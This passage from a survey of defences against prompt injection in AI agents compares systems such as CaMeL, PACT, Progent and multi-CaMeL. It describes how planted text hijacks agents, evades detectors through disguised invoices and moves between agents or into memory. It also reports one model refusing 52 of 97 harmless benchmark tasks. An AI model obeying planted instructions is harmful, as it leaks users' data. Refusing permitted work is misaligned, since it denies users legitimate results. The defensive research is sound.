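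A program can handle the meeting request if the policy allows it, because the program can contain the condition and the quarantined model can extract the date. This may explain some of CaMeL's results in the Slack setting. Costa and colleagues counted nine of the 21 Slack tasks as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent reads. With GPT-5.4 and no policies, CaMeL completed 17 of the 21, so it must have handled at least five of those nine with a program written in advance.

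Because AgentDojo has few tasks that require the agent to change its plan, the 77% figure probably overstates how well CaMeL would handle less predictable work. When a request requires acting on untrusted content, CaMeL can ask the user for approval, as RTBAS does.

Websites are also difficult because the meaning of a click depends on the current page and many actions appear only after earlier ones, as *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out. A planning model can plan a call to an ordinary mail tool, which has a name and a known effect, but it can't name a button it has never seen.

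Foerster and colleagues found that their long branching plans retained at most 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps helped by a fixed routine of checking the screen before acting. The researchers count a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeds, so the scores are higher than a user would see from one attempt.

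### Choosing a narrower agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can be made reliably secure. They recommend designing agents for narrower jobs, so that untrusted input can never trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns for doing this, which a developer can combine.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still affect |
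|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu and sees no results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading | The content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual model | The planning model handles variables and the quarantined model reads them | The quarantined model's answers |
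| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt after turning it into an action | The action chosen before the removal |

The last pattern deals with attacks in the user's own prompt, including text the user pasted in by mistake. The others mainly protect against text that arrives through tools.

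Suppose the company wants its assistant to find this month's invoices and send them to accounting. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model reading it to wrongly classify it as an invoice, but it can't affect the answer about any other file or change where the invoices go.

The restrictions have to cover the arguments passed to each tool as well as the choice of tools. If a plan allows only searching for files and moving them, planted text could still make the agent find a confidential file and move it to a public drive. Narrow designs also give up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. If a database assistant's model never sees the result of a query, it can't detect that the query failed to answer the user's question and try another.

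### Letting the user approve an instruction

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) starts from the same separation but adds a controlled way for untrusted text to become an instruction. The system has a trusted agent with full access and an untrusted agent with little or none. The trusted agent receives references such as #DATA0 in place of untrusted text. It can use these references in tool calls or ask the untrusted agent a question about the text.

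Two checks run outside the models. The first warns the user when untrusted data is about to enter a privileged tool call or the final answer. The second warns the user when the trusted agent asks to treat untrusted text as an instruction. If the user approves, the text enters the trusted agent's context and the agent can follow it.

In the Dana case, the first check would interrupt even the legitimate email, because the summary comes from the supplier. The warning would show the text, its source and where it is going. If the user had instead asked the assistant to follow any instructions in the supplier's message, the second check would show the user those instructions. A careful user might spot the planted request, but one who approved the whole message would give the attacker the trusted agent's full authority.

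Kim and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed without any attack succeeding. Across four models from 2024, this share was 27.84% for an ordinary agent and 55.67% for one using Prompt Flow Integrity. No attacks succeeded against the latter, but they counted an attack as stopped whenever the user received a warning, which assumes that the user never approves a harmful action.

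They also report no false alarms, but they count a warning as correct whenever a privileged action uses untrusted data, even if the user wanted that action. The system gave 1.49 warnings per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks before every tool call. At that rate, someone who delegates 20 tasks a day would still see about 30 warnings.

Prompt Flow Integrity used about 91% more tokens on AgentDojo and took 63% longer. On a second benchmark, with command-line tasks, the increases were 254% and 215%. In about three quarters of 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed and Prompt Flow Integrity didn't, the trusted agent had misused the references or asked the untrusted agent a poor question. Newer models might make fewer of these mistakes.

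### Letting the reading agent keep its tools

The quarantined model in CaMeL can't look anything up. If the supplier's message refers to an earlier delivery note, the model can't read the note unless the planning model included fetching it in the plan. Zhou and colleagues remove this restriction in ELBA, their Haskell implementation of language-based agent control.

In ELBA, the main agent can start a subagent inside an isolated part of the program. When the subagent reads the supplier's message, the subagent's integrity label drops to the supplier's level. It can still call any tool that the policy allows at this level, so it might open the delivery note and use it in the summary, but the label check would block an email to the outside address. The subagent returns the summary as a sealed value with a label. The main agent can pass this value to a tool without reading it, so the main agent's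 own label stays the same.

This is Biba's low-water-mark rule applied separately to each subagent. The dual-model pattern is a special case in which the subagent has no tools. If the subagent has tools, security depends on a correct label check in every tool.

The table shows how many of the 21 Slack tasks each system completed with no attack.

| System | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 | Total of 84 |
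|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA, no policies | 18 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 64 |
| CaMeL, no policies | 15 | 16 | 17 | 13 | 61 |
| ELBA, with policies | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 37 |
| CaMeL, with policies | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 20 |

Without policies, the two systems completed nearly the same number of tasks, so planning in advance seems to have reduced CaMeL's total only slightly. With policies, ELBA completed almost twice as many tasks as CaMeL, though still over 40% fewer than it did without them. The sample is small, and with Opus 4.8 the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.4 points in CaMeL's favour to 34.1 points in ELBA's. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of giving subagents tools, because Zhou and colleagues built ELBA and used a different style of policy for it.

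Both systems resisted all of the benchmark's attacks even without policies, so the researchers designed a harsher test for ELBA. Whenever a subagent received planted text, they replaced its entire prompt with that text, as if the attacker had taken full control of it. Between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with them. AgentDojo's scorer counted the attack as successful in 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies, but the researchers checked these by hand and found no violation. This result is better evidence than a low score against fixed attacks, because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the planted text. During this test, ELBA completed 40% to 48% of the user's tasks with policies and 67% to 76% without them.

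ELBA also took about three times as long to run as CaMeL, mainly because it calls a model again as new data arrives. ELBA still can't fully carry out a request to do whatever the supplier asks in the message. A subagent can read the message and look up what the supplier wants to know, but by then its label is too low for it to send Dana an email, whether that instruction is genuine or planted.

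## Rules for individual tool arguments

The email to Dana is one tool call, but its body argument holds the information and its recipient argument determines who gets it. The user asked for a summary of the supplier's message, so the supplier's text has to affect the body, but it must not affect the recipient. A defence that treats the whole call as one unit can't enforce both requirements.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, call arguments like the recipient authority-bearing, because they direct the agent's power. Web addresses, file paths, account numbers and shell commands usually belong to this group too. The researchers compare two emails that an agent might send after reading a web page:

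| | Source of the recipient | Source of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Honest email | The user | The web page |
| Attack | The web page | The web page |

A monitor that applies one trust threshold to the whole call must block both emails or allow both, because each contains text from the page. It therefore either blocks the legitimate email or lets the attack through. Checking each argument separately allows the monitor to distinguish the two.

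This argument is sound, but Fan and colleagues apply it too broadly when they describe FIDES and CaMeL as whole-call defences. Costa and colleagues suggested a rule for FIDES that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted body, and CaMeL's interpreter tags each value separately. Both systems can express the rule the Dana task needs if a developer writes it for the email tool. Fan and colleagues' own system, PACT, uses such rules as the standard form for every policy and tries to generate them automatically.

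### Roles, origins and trust levels

PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts) is a monitor that checks each tool call just before it runs. Every tool has a contract that assigns each argument one of six roles.

| Role | Examples | Usual minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, account | User |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | User or trusted, depending on the tool |
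| Credential | Password, access key | Trusted |
| Content | Message body, summary, report | External |
| Selector | Identifier, filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | A flag such as "overwrite" | Depends on the tool |

The trust levels run from *trusted* (constants set by the agent's own software) through *user* and *tool output* down to *external*, which covers web pages, email and retrieved files. Each value v in a run carries a tag with three parts:

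π(v) = ⟨O, τ, B⟩

O is the set of sources that contributed to the value, τ is its trust level, and B is a set of obligations, meaning conditions that something still has to satisfy. When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

When two values are combined, the result keeps every source and obligation from both and takes the lower of their trust levels. Ordinary processing can therefore never raise a value's trust level or erase its history.

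Before a tool runs, PACT checks that each argument

- has at least the minimum trust for its role,
- has no source that the contract forbids for that argument, and
- has no outstanding obligations.

If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call, but a contract can name a trusted procedure that overrides one specific failure for one role. The value keeps its original sources, so the exception doesn't carry over to other uses.

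The list of sources can catch attacks that the trust level misses. Suppose an internal tool reformats text from a web page and returns it as ordinary tool output. The trust level now looks acceptable for some purposes, but the page is still listed as a source, and a contract can forbid that source. When Fan and colleagues turned off this tracking across steps in a controlled test, the defense stopped 80% of attacks, down from 100%.

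### The email to Dana under PACT

In the Dana task, PACT would ideally assign these tags (there are no obligations):

| Value | Sources | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's address | The user's request | User |
| The summary | The supplier's message | External |
| The order total | The finance folder | Tool output |
| The body, with summary and total | The supplier's message, the finance folder | External |
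| The outside address | The supplier's message | External |

The contract for the email tool classifies the recipient as a target argument and the body as a content argument. The email to Dana passes because her address comes from the user and the body may contain external text. The planted email fails because its recipient is an external value, which the contract doesn't allow in a target argument.

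PACT gets this result while letting the model read the supplier's message. In the basic FIDES agent, even Dana's address becomes untrusted once the model has read that message. PACT instead matches the address with the user's request and gives it the user's trust level. The agent can therefore change its plan after reading the message and still act, but PACT has to trace each value to its source.

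PACT's trust levels also measure reliability, not secrecy, so they wouldn't keep the order total out of a thank-you note to the supplier, because the user chose that recipient and the body may contain anything. The contract could forbid the finance folder as a source for email bodies, but that rule would apply to every recipient and so block the email to Dana too. FIDES's permitted-flow check would stop the leak to the supplier.

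### What happens when PACT has to guess

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT with correct contracts and tags supplied by hand. In 17 small scenarios, it allowed all nine honest actions and blocked all eight attacks. They also tested simplified reimplementations of the rules in CaMeL and FIDES. The CaMeL version blocked every attack but also stopped six honest actions, while the FIDES version stopped three honest actions and missed five attacks. The researchers designed the scenarios around the case that a single verdict on the whole call can't handle, so PACT's perfect score mainly confirms that it works as expected.

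In practice, PACT's software has to infer the tags. It drafts each contract from the tool's name, argument names and description, and treats a field called "recipient" or "url" as a target. While the agent runs, the software looks for exact matches between an argument and earlier text, then applies rules for common transformations, and uses a language model for any arguments it still can't trace. If it can't determine where an authority-bearing argument came from, it treats the argument as low-trust.

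On 20 real Model Context Protocol tools, this software assigned the correct role 87.1% of the time and the correct provenance 77.4% of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent, both assignments would be correct about two thirds of the time. Many errors are harmless or only block useful work, but some weaken security. The most serious error is treating a tool's output as more reliable than it is, because none of PACT's other checks compensates for it.

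When Fan and colleagues assigned half of all roles at random, PACT still stopped 88% of attacks and completed 72% of tasks. It stopped only 40% when they labelled every target as content. A company could make this kind of systematic error if, for example, its tools used an unusual name for the recipient field.

The automatic version then ran on all 97 user tasks and all 27 injection tasks in AgentDojo. On the three models that Fan and colleagues call the strongest, PACT and CaMeL both reached 100% security, and PACT completed more user tasks.

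| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL | PACT | Attack goals that failed, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |

PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL and 4 to 13 points fewer than an undefended agent. Its 100% security score is much weaker evidence than it seems. With 27 attack goals, a score of 96.3% means one attack succeeded, so PACT had only one successful attack to prevent on each of the two Qwen models and three on GPT-4o-mini. For two other models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in its text and 100% in its results table.

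PACT needs the roles as well as the checks on individual arguments. On AgentDojo, a version without roles that required every argument to come from the user stopped all attacks but completed only 14.4% of tasks. Another version without roles, which accepted external text in every argument, completed 18.6% of tasks and stopped 92.6% of attacks. With roles, PACT also completed 18.6% of tasks and stopped 96.3% of attacks. The low completion rates suggest that this test used Qwen-turbo, the weakest of the five models, which completed 20.6% of tasks with no defence.

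Fan and colleagues also tried 25 attacks written with knowledge of PACT's design, and none succeeded. But these tests, like the 17 scenarios, used the controlled setting. An attacker facing the automatic version would try to mislead the software that guesses where values came from.

### Choosing the tool, and harmful text in the body

PACT controls the arguments of a tool call, not whether the agent should make the call. Suppose the user asks the assistant to prepare an email to Dana but not send it yet, and planted text gets the assistant to send it. Dana's address came from the user, so PACT would not block the call. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks, in which the model picks a harmful tool and fills its arguments with trusted values.

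They also don't cover harmful text in a field that may contain outside text, so PACT, like FIDES and CaMeL, wouldn't stop a misleading summary from reaching Dana. A program change or a database command may look like the body of a message, but it is dangerous because it takes effect when the receiving system runs it.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) builds on PACT to cover some of these cases. Its system, CXI, requires separate permission for the choice of tool, for each protected argument and for making the call at all. It also checks what a piece of code or a database command would do. All these permissions must refer to the same exact action, so an attacker can't use permission for one call to make another. In 400 test runs with coding agents, the agents completed 231 tasks safely, and no unauthorised action got through.

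CXI treats the choice of a tool as untrusted if untrusted text influenced it, even when the tool's name comes from a trusted list. This is the right rule for the early email to Dana, but it requires a record of what influenced the model's decision. CXI rejects a call when that record is missing or ambiguous. No tracker can yet produce this record reliably for a language model, so a careful implementation would probably reject many useful calls.

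### Progent checks the value but not its source

Progent also restricts individual arguments, but it doesn't track where they came from. According to Narisetty and colleagues, ordinary code checks each tool's name and arguments against a set of rules to decide whether to allow the call. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can revise them as the agent works. Developers can put Progent between an agent and its tools without changing the agent.

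In the Dana case, Progent could stop the leak as well as PACT does. The user named Dana, so the model can write a rule that permits email only to her address. But if the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, the account number is in the file, so the rules can't contain it in advance. PACT would block the payment because the number came from outside, even if the bill were genuine. Progent's model would have to decide whether to permit the account after reading text that an attacker may have written. If the text fools the model, it adds the attacker's account to the rules and the payment passes the check.

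Progent's developers reported that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also attacked the model that revises the rules and found success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

### AutoDojo's adaptive attacks

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test defences against an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. It starts with attack texts from existing research. In each of six rounds, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) is given a ranking of previous attempts, generates possible reasons why they worked or failed, and writes a new attack text. AutoDojo then tests the text on the defended agent and adds the result to the ranking.

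Because the attacker doesn't know the user's request, one text has to work across all the requests that lead the agent to read it.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models on 389 security cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. They left out the office setting, the one closest to the Dana example, because in a preliminary test the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini, the easiest of the five models to attack.

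| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
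| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter look for planted instructions in what the agent reads and remove them. AutoDojo got past PIGuard by writing text that didn't look like an instruction. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attack was an ordinary invoice with the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard passed it on unchanged, and the agent paid. A rule that checks where the account number came from wouldn't depend on how the invoice was worded.

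The last four defences in the table constrain the agent's actions. In DRIFT, a model plans a sequence of tool calls from the user's request and then judges whether later steps fit the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content, much as PACT does. Adaptive attacks made little difference to Progent, CaMeL or ROPE, but they more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT, probably because DRIFT relies on a model's judgement at run time.

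The fixed attack sometimes did better than AutoDojo because Ma and colleagues required AutoDojo to produce a new text, even when one of its starting texts worked better. A real attacker could use either, so the higher number in each row is the better estimate.

Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL show the same general pattern across all five models, but at very different costs.

| Defence | Success of AutoDojo, range over five models | Change in tasks completed, no attack |
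|---|---|---|
| Progent | 0.5% to 7.7% | −3.5 to −10.6 points |
| DRIFT | 1.0% to 9.0% | +3.5 to −29.9 points |
| CaMeL | 0.0% to 1.8% | −24.6 to −50.9 points |

CaMeL was the most secure of the three and lost by far the most utility on average. All the successful attacks against it came from the travel setting, where one of the attacker's goals is to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. CaMeL isn't designed to prevent misleading answers, which may explain why these attacks succeeded. Its utility was far below what its designers reported with o3, a stronger model, although the two tests cover different tasks.

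Nobody appears to have run AutoDojo against PACT, but ROPE's results give some idea of how PACT's rule might hold up. On GPT-4o-mini, ROPE lowered utility by about 7 points and kept the attack success rate below 7%. It did worse in Slack, where 15.2% of fixed attacks and 11.4% of adaptive ones succeeded. Several of AutoDojo's developers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

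AutoDojo's attacker has far less knowledge and computing power than the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests. AutoDojo also developed its attacks on Progent and DRIFT while a cheaper model wrote and checked the defenses' rules, then measured success with GPT-4o in that role. Attacks developed against the GPT-4o configuration might have succeeded more often.

### Requests that leave the action open

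Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much each request leaves for outside text to decide. The Dana task has similar variants:

| Type of request | Example | AgentDojo tasks of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | Send the order total to Dana at this address | 17 |
| Parameter open | Send the total to the contact named in the message | 36 |
| Action open | Deal with the supplier's message | 4 |

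With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of fully specified cases, 63.9% of parameter-open cases and 87.5% of action-open cases. Filters reduced all three rates, but the rates still differed widely when the attacker adapted. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2% of cases, respectively.

An open-ended request makes the attacker's job easier because the injected text doesn't have to contradict the user. If the user asks the assistant to deal with the supplier's message, the user already expects that message to contain things like a request to send some figures.

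The result for action-open requests comes from only four user tasks and 24 security cases, so the outcome of one case changes the rate by about four percentage points. AgentDyn has a larger sample of 12 action-open tasks and 114 cases. It covers coding on GitHub, shopping and everyday errands, and its outside text often contains instructions that the agent has to follow to finish the task.

On AgentDyn, the fixed attack again succeeded least often when the request was fully specified (23.6% with GPT-4o-mini and 20.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash). It succeeded more often on action-open requests than on parameter-open ones with GPT-4o-mini (73.7% against 58.0%), but less often with Gemini (57.0% against 68.3%). In the everyday errands, the type of request made little difference, possibly because the agent called much the same tools and read the same planted text whatever the user had asked. The evidence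 that fully specified requests are safer is therefore stronger than the evidence that leaving the action open is riskier than leaving a parameter open.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE mostly closed the gap on AgentDojo. Ma and colleagues report attack success rates of no more than 11% for every type of request, but their detailed results show that AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against Progent in 5 of 24 action-open cases (20.8%) with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

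Some of this protection comes from refusing to do the work. On many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read data, because the user's request doesn't mention anything else. This blocks the planted action, but it also blocks whatever the user wanted done. AgentDyn shows how expensive that can be:

| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success of AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | Success of AutoDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
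|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 36.7% | 59.1% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 12.7% | 4.1% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 18.3% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 25.0% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

Progent kept most of its utility on AgentDojo but almost none on AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn because it requires extensive policies for each setting. They report that in AgentDyn's own evaluation, CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. ROPE did much better than the others, which suggests that a rule about sources can handle changes of plan better than a list of permitted actions.

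### Testing Progent with a weaker model

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attacker who knows which defence is running. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, a security company whose products use the same general approach, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and as the model that writes Progent's rules. For each setting, they combined the first eight user tasks with all the injection tasks and repeated the whole test three times.

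The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules. The planted text presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved, to try to make the model loosen the rules and allow it.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
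| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did slightly better in banking and worse in Slack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the low success rate may be due more to the attack than to Progent. The numbers are also small. With eight user tasks and five injection tasks, successful attacks in Slack fell from about four per run to about two.

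The office setting can't be used to compare the defences, since no attack succeeded there even without one. In the one run the researchers checked, the agent had read the planted text and carried on answering the user's question. The model could achieve three of the six attack goals when asked directly, so inability explains only part of the result. The researchers suggest that a small model is less likely to start taking actions when the user has asked only for information. The three tested settings also leave out travel, where the agent got stuck in long loops.

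With Progent, the agent completed an average of 27.1% of user tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The results agree with those of Progent's developers, who used GPT-4o. But neither test included an attack that reaches its goal using only actions the rules already allow, such as putting the order total in the thank-you note. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next experiment.

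### Rules for shell commands

Argument rules are easiest to apply when a tool has clearly named arguments. But coding agents often have just one tool, which runs whatever command the model writes. The destination of a file transfer might then be anywhere in a long command, or inside a script that the command runs.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to adapt Progent and CaMeL to such an agent for the INFUSE benchmark. Their version of Progent splits each command into smaller operations and blocks any that aren't on a list drawn up from the user's task. Their version of CaMeL also makes its policy from the user's task and never changes it in response to what the agent reads, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes CaMeL, including the interpreter and the quarantined model. The same model therefore reads the untrusted text and chooses the commands, and no program tracks where each value came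 from.

The researchers ran each version on 200 combinations of task and attack per model.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent-style | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL-style | Progent-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
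| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

Neither control measurably reduced attack success for any model. The only clear change was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent-style control. That model's low starting rate may be misleading, because Nguyen and colleagues attribute its low rate in the main benchmark to a spending cap that cut runs short.

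The scoring may also understate the control's benefit. A language model read the record of each run and counted the agent as compromised if the planted text had influenced its decisions. An agent that tried to carry out the attack could therefore count as compromised even if the control had blocked the command. Checking files and network traffic for actual damage would be a fairer test of a defence meant to limit the harm a misled model can do.

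Nguyen and colleagues claim only that these adaptations fail, not that the original systems would. In the same tests, the only added defence that helped was Meta SecAlign, which changes the model's weights. It reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on a small Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a larger one. But these attacks were fixed, and Meta SecAlign did not withstand Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

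## Labels across memory, summaries and other agents

FIDES and CaMeL keep labels in the program that runs the agent, not in the text itself. If the office assistant saves its summary of the supplier's message to a file, or pastes it into a request to another agent, the label is lost unless a developer has built a way to pass it along. The supplier's text can then end up where the user's words or the company's own records are normally kept, and the next reader will probably trust it as much as those.

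### One agent's data becomes another agent's request

Developers often divide work between a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, and specialised agents that it calls like tools. Suppose the company replaces its office assistant with an orchestrator and three such agents, one to read mail, one to read the finance folder and one to send email. Each runs CaMeL, so its planning model writes a program before any untrusted text arrives.

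The mail agent returns the supplier's message, and the orchestrator's quarantined model summarises it. At this point, no planning model has read the message. The orchestrator then asks the sending agent to email Dana and pastes the summary and the order total into that request. The sending agent treats the request as its user's words, so its planning model reads all of it, including any planted instruction that survived the summary. The planning model may then write a program that sends two emails, one to Dana and one that the planted instruction asked for.

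Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they demonstrated it with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, but the applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the details to an outside email address too. The orchestrator and the database agent wrote the same programs with or without the planted instruction, but the notification agent added a step that emailed the details to the outside address.

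The researchers had turned off CaMeL's data policies, but a policy in the notification agent probably wouldn't have helped. The outside address was now written into that agent's program, so its interpreter would have treated the address as trusted.

Protecting each agent separately stops attacks that have to hijack the agent reading the untrusted text. An attack that tries to make a database agent open a private database failed in all five trials.

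### When protection composes

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that protecting each agent separately is enough only under narrow conditions. They consider agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests only from the one above it and the user talks only to the top one. An agent has control-flow integrity if its plan is based only on trusted information. In a tree with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted text, the whole system lacks this integrity even if every agent has it.

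The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough for some request to make an agent use one tool's result in its call to another. There are two cases:

- If the agent that reads the untrusted text has another agent below it, some request will make it put that text into its instructions to the lower agent.
- If it has an agent above it, it can return the text as an answer, and some request will make the upper agent put that answer into a second instruction to the same lower agent.

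In both cases, untrusted text shapes an agent's plan. Many ordinary requests may still be safe, because the theorem shows only that at least one request is vulnerable. But a company can't rely on its staff to avoid the vulnerable requests, which include "summarise this and send it to Dana".

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of variables, which that model can refer to but not read. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the tags on variables as they pass between agents. In the Dana case, the message would tell the email agent to send the attached content to Dana, with the summary and the total as variables. The planted request would arrive inside a variable, so it couldn't add a step to that agent's plan.

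The agents' protections now combine, because each agent's plan depends only on trusted text. Replacing every call to an agent with that agent's plan gives a single plan for the whole system. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of this plan runs, as in single-agent CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracker, so a value that depends on an untrusted condition could still enter a message undetected.

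To test this, the researchers built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each AgentDojo setting among two to four agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 security cases per model and measured utility by running the 97 user tasks without an attack. "Separate" means each agent runs ordinary CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Separate | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Separate | Multi-CaMeL |
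|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

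The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is about nine attacks in 4,745 runs. All were cases of boundary laundering, which fits the theory, but the benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit the boundary between agents. An attacker who knew that the orchestrator pasted summaries into requests would probably succeed more often. The proof and the demonstration are therefore better reasons to use two channels than the benchmark result is.

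Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra performance loss from multi-CaMeL modest. That is fair for the industrial maintenance tasks in their other benchmark, AssetOpsBench, where the extra loss averaged 3.2 percentage points. On MultiAgentDojo it averaged almost 9 points, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost more than 13. Most of the total loss comes from CaMeL, because it plans in advance. The strongest models lose less. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its figures look low. On the remaining tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either CaMeL or multi-CaMeL.

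### ServiceNow's agents recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can discover one another and share tasks. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes how Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, planted an instruction in a support ticket. An agent with a simple job, such as sorting tickets, read the instruction and called on other agents that could read customer records and send email.

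According to The Hacker News (2025), the agents run by default with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, not those of the person who planted the text. That user is often an administrator, so someone allowed only to file tickets can use an administrator's access through the agent.

Giving each agent a narrow job didn't contain the attack, because the first agent could find other agents that had the tools it lacked. AppOmni partly blames a default setting that groups agents into teams, and reports that the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features turned on. The agent that read the ticket was hijacked, which didn't happen in the CaMeL demonstration. Because of this, separate channels between agents would help only if that agent also made its plan before reading the ticket.

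ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but AdExchanger reported in early 2026 that the feature was still on by default. The reply is accurate in that, as in the Dana case, no access check failed. But a customer who approved each agent's permissions separately may not have realised what the agents could do together.

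The advice to customers is to supervise agents that have powerful tools, turn off a setting that lets agents act without supervision, and separate agents by duty. Costello thinks only human approval would fix the problem. Multi-CaMeL suggests a technical fix is possible, though it would make the agents somewhat less useful and ServiceNow would have to rebuild them around it. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, lists the finding as risk research, not an incident.

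### Text that returns from memory

Many agents save notes between sessions. Suppose the supplier's message states as fact that an outside address receives copies of order totals, and the assistant saves this as company practice. A month later, the user asks it to send the new total "to the usual people", and the assistant finds the outside address in its own notes. The supplier's message is no longer in the context, so a check on the current session would find nothing from an outsider.

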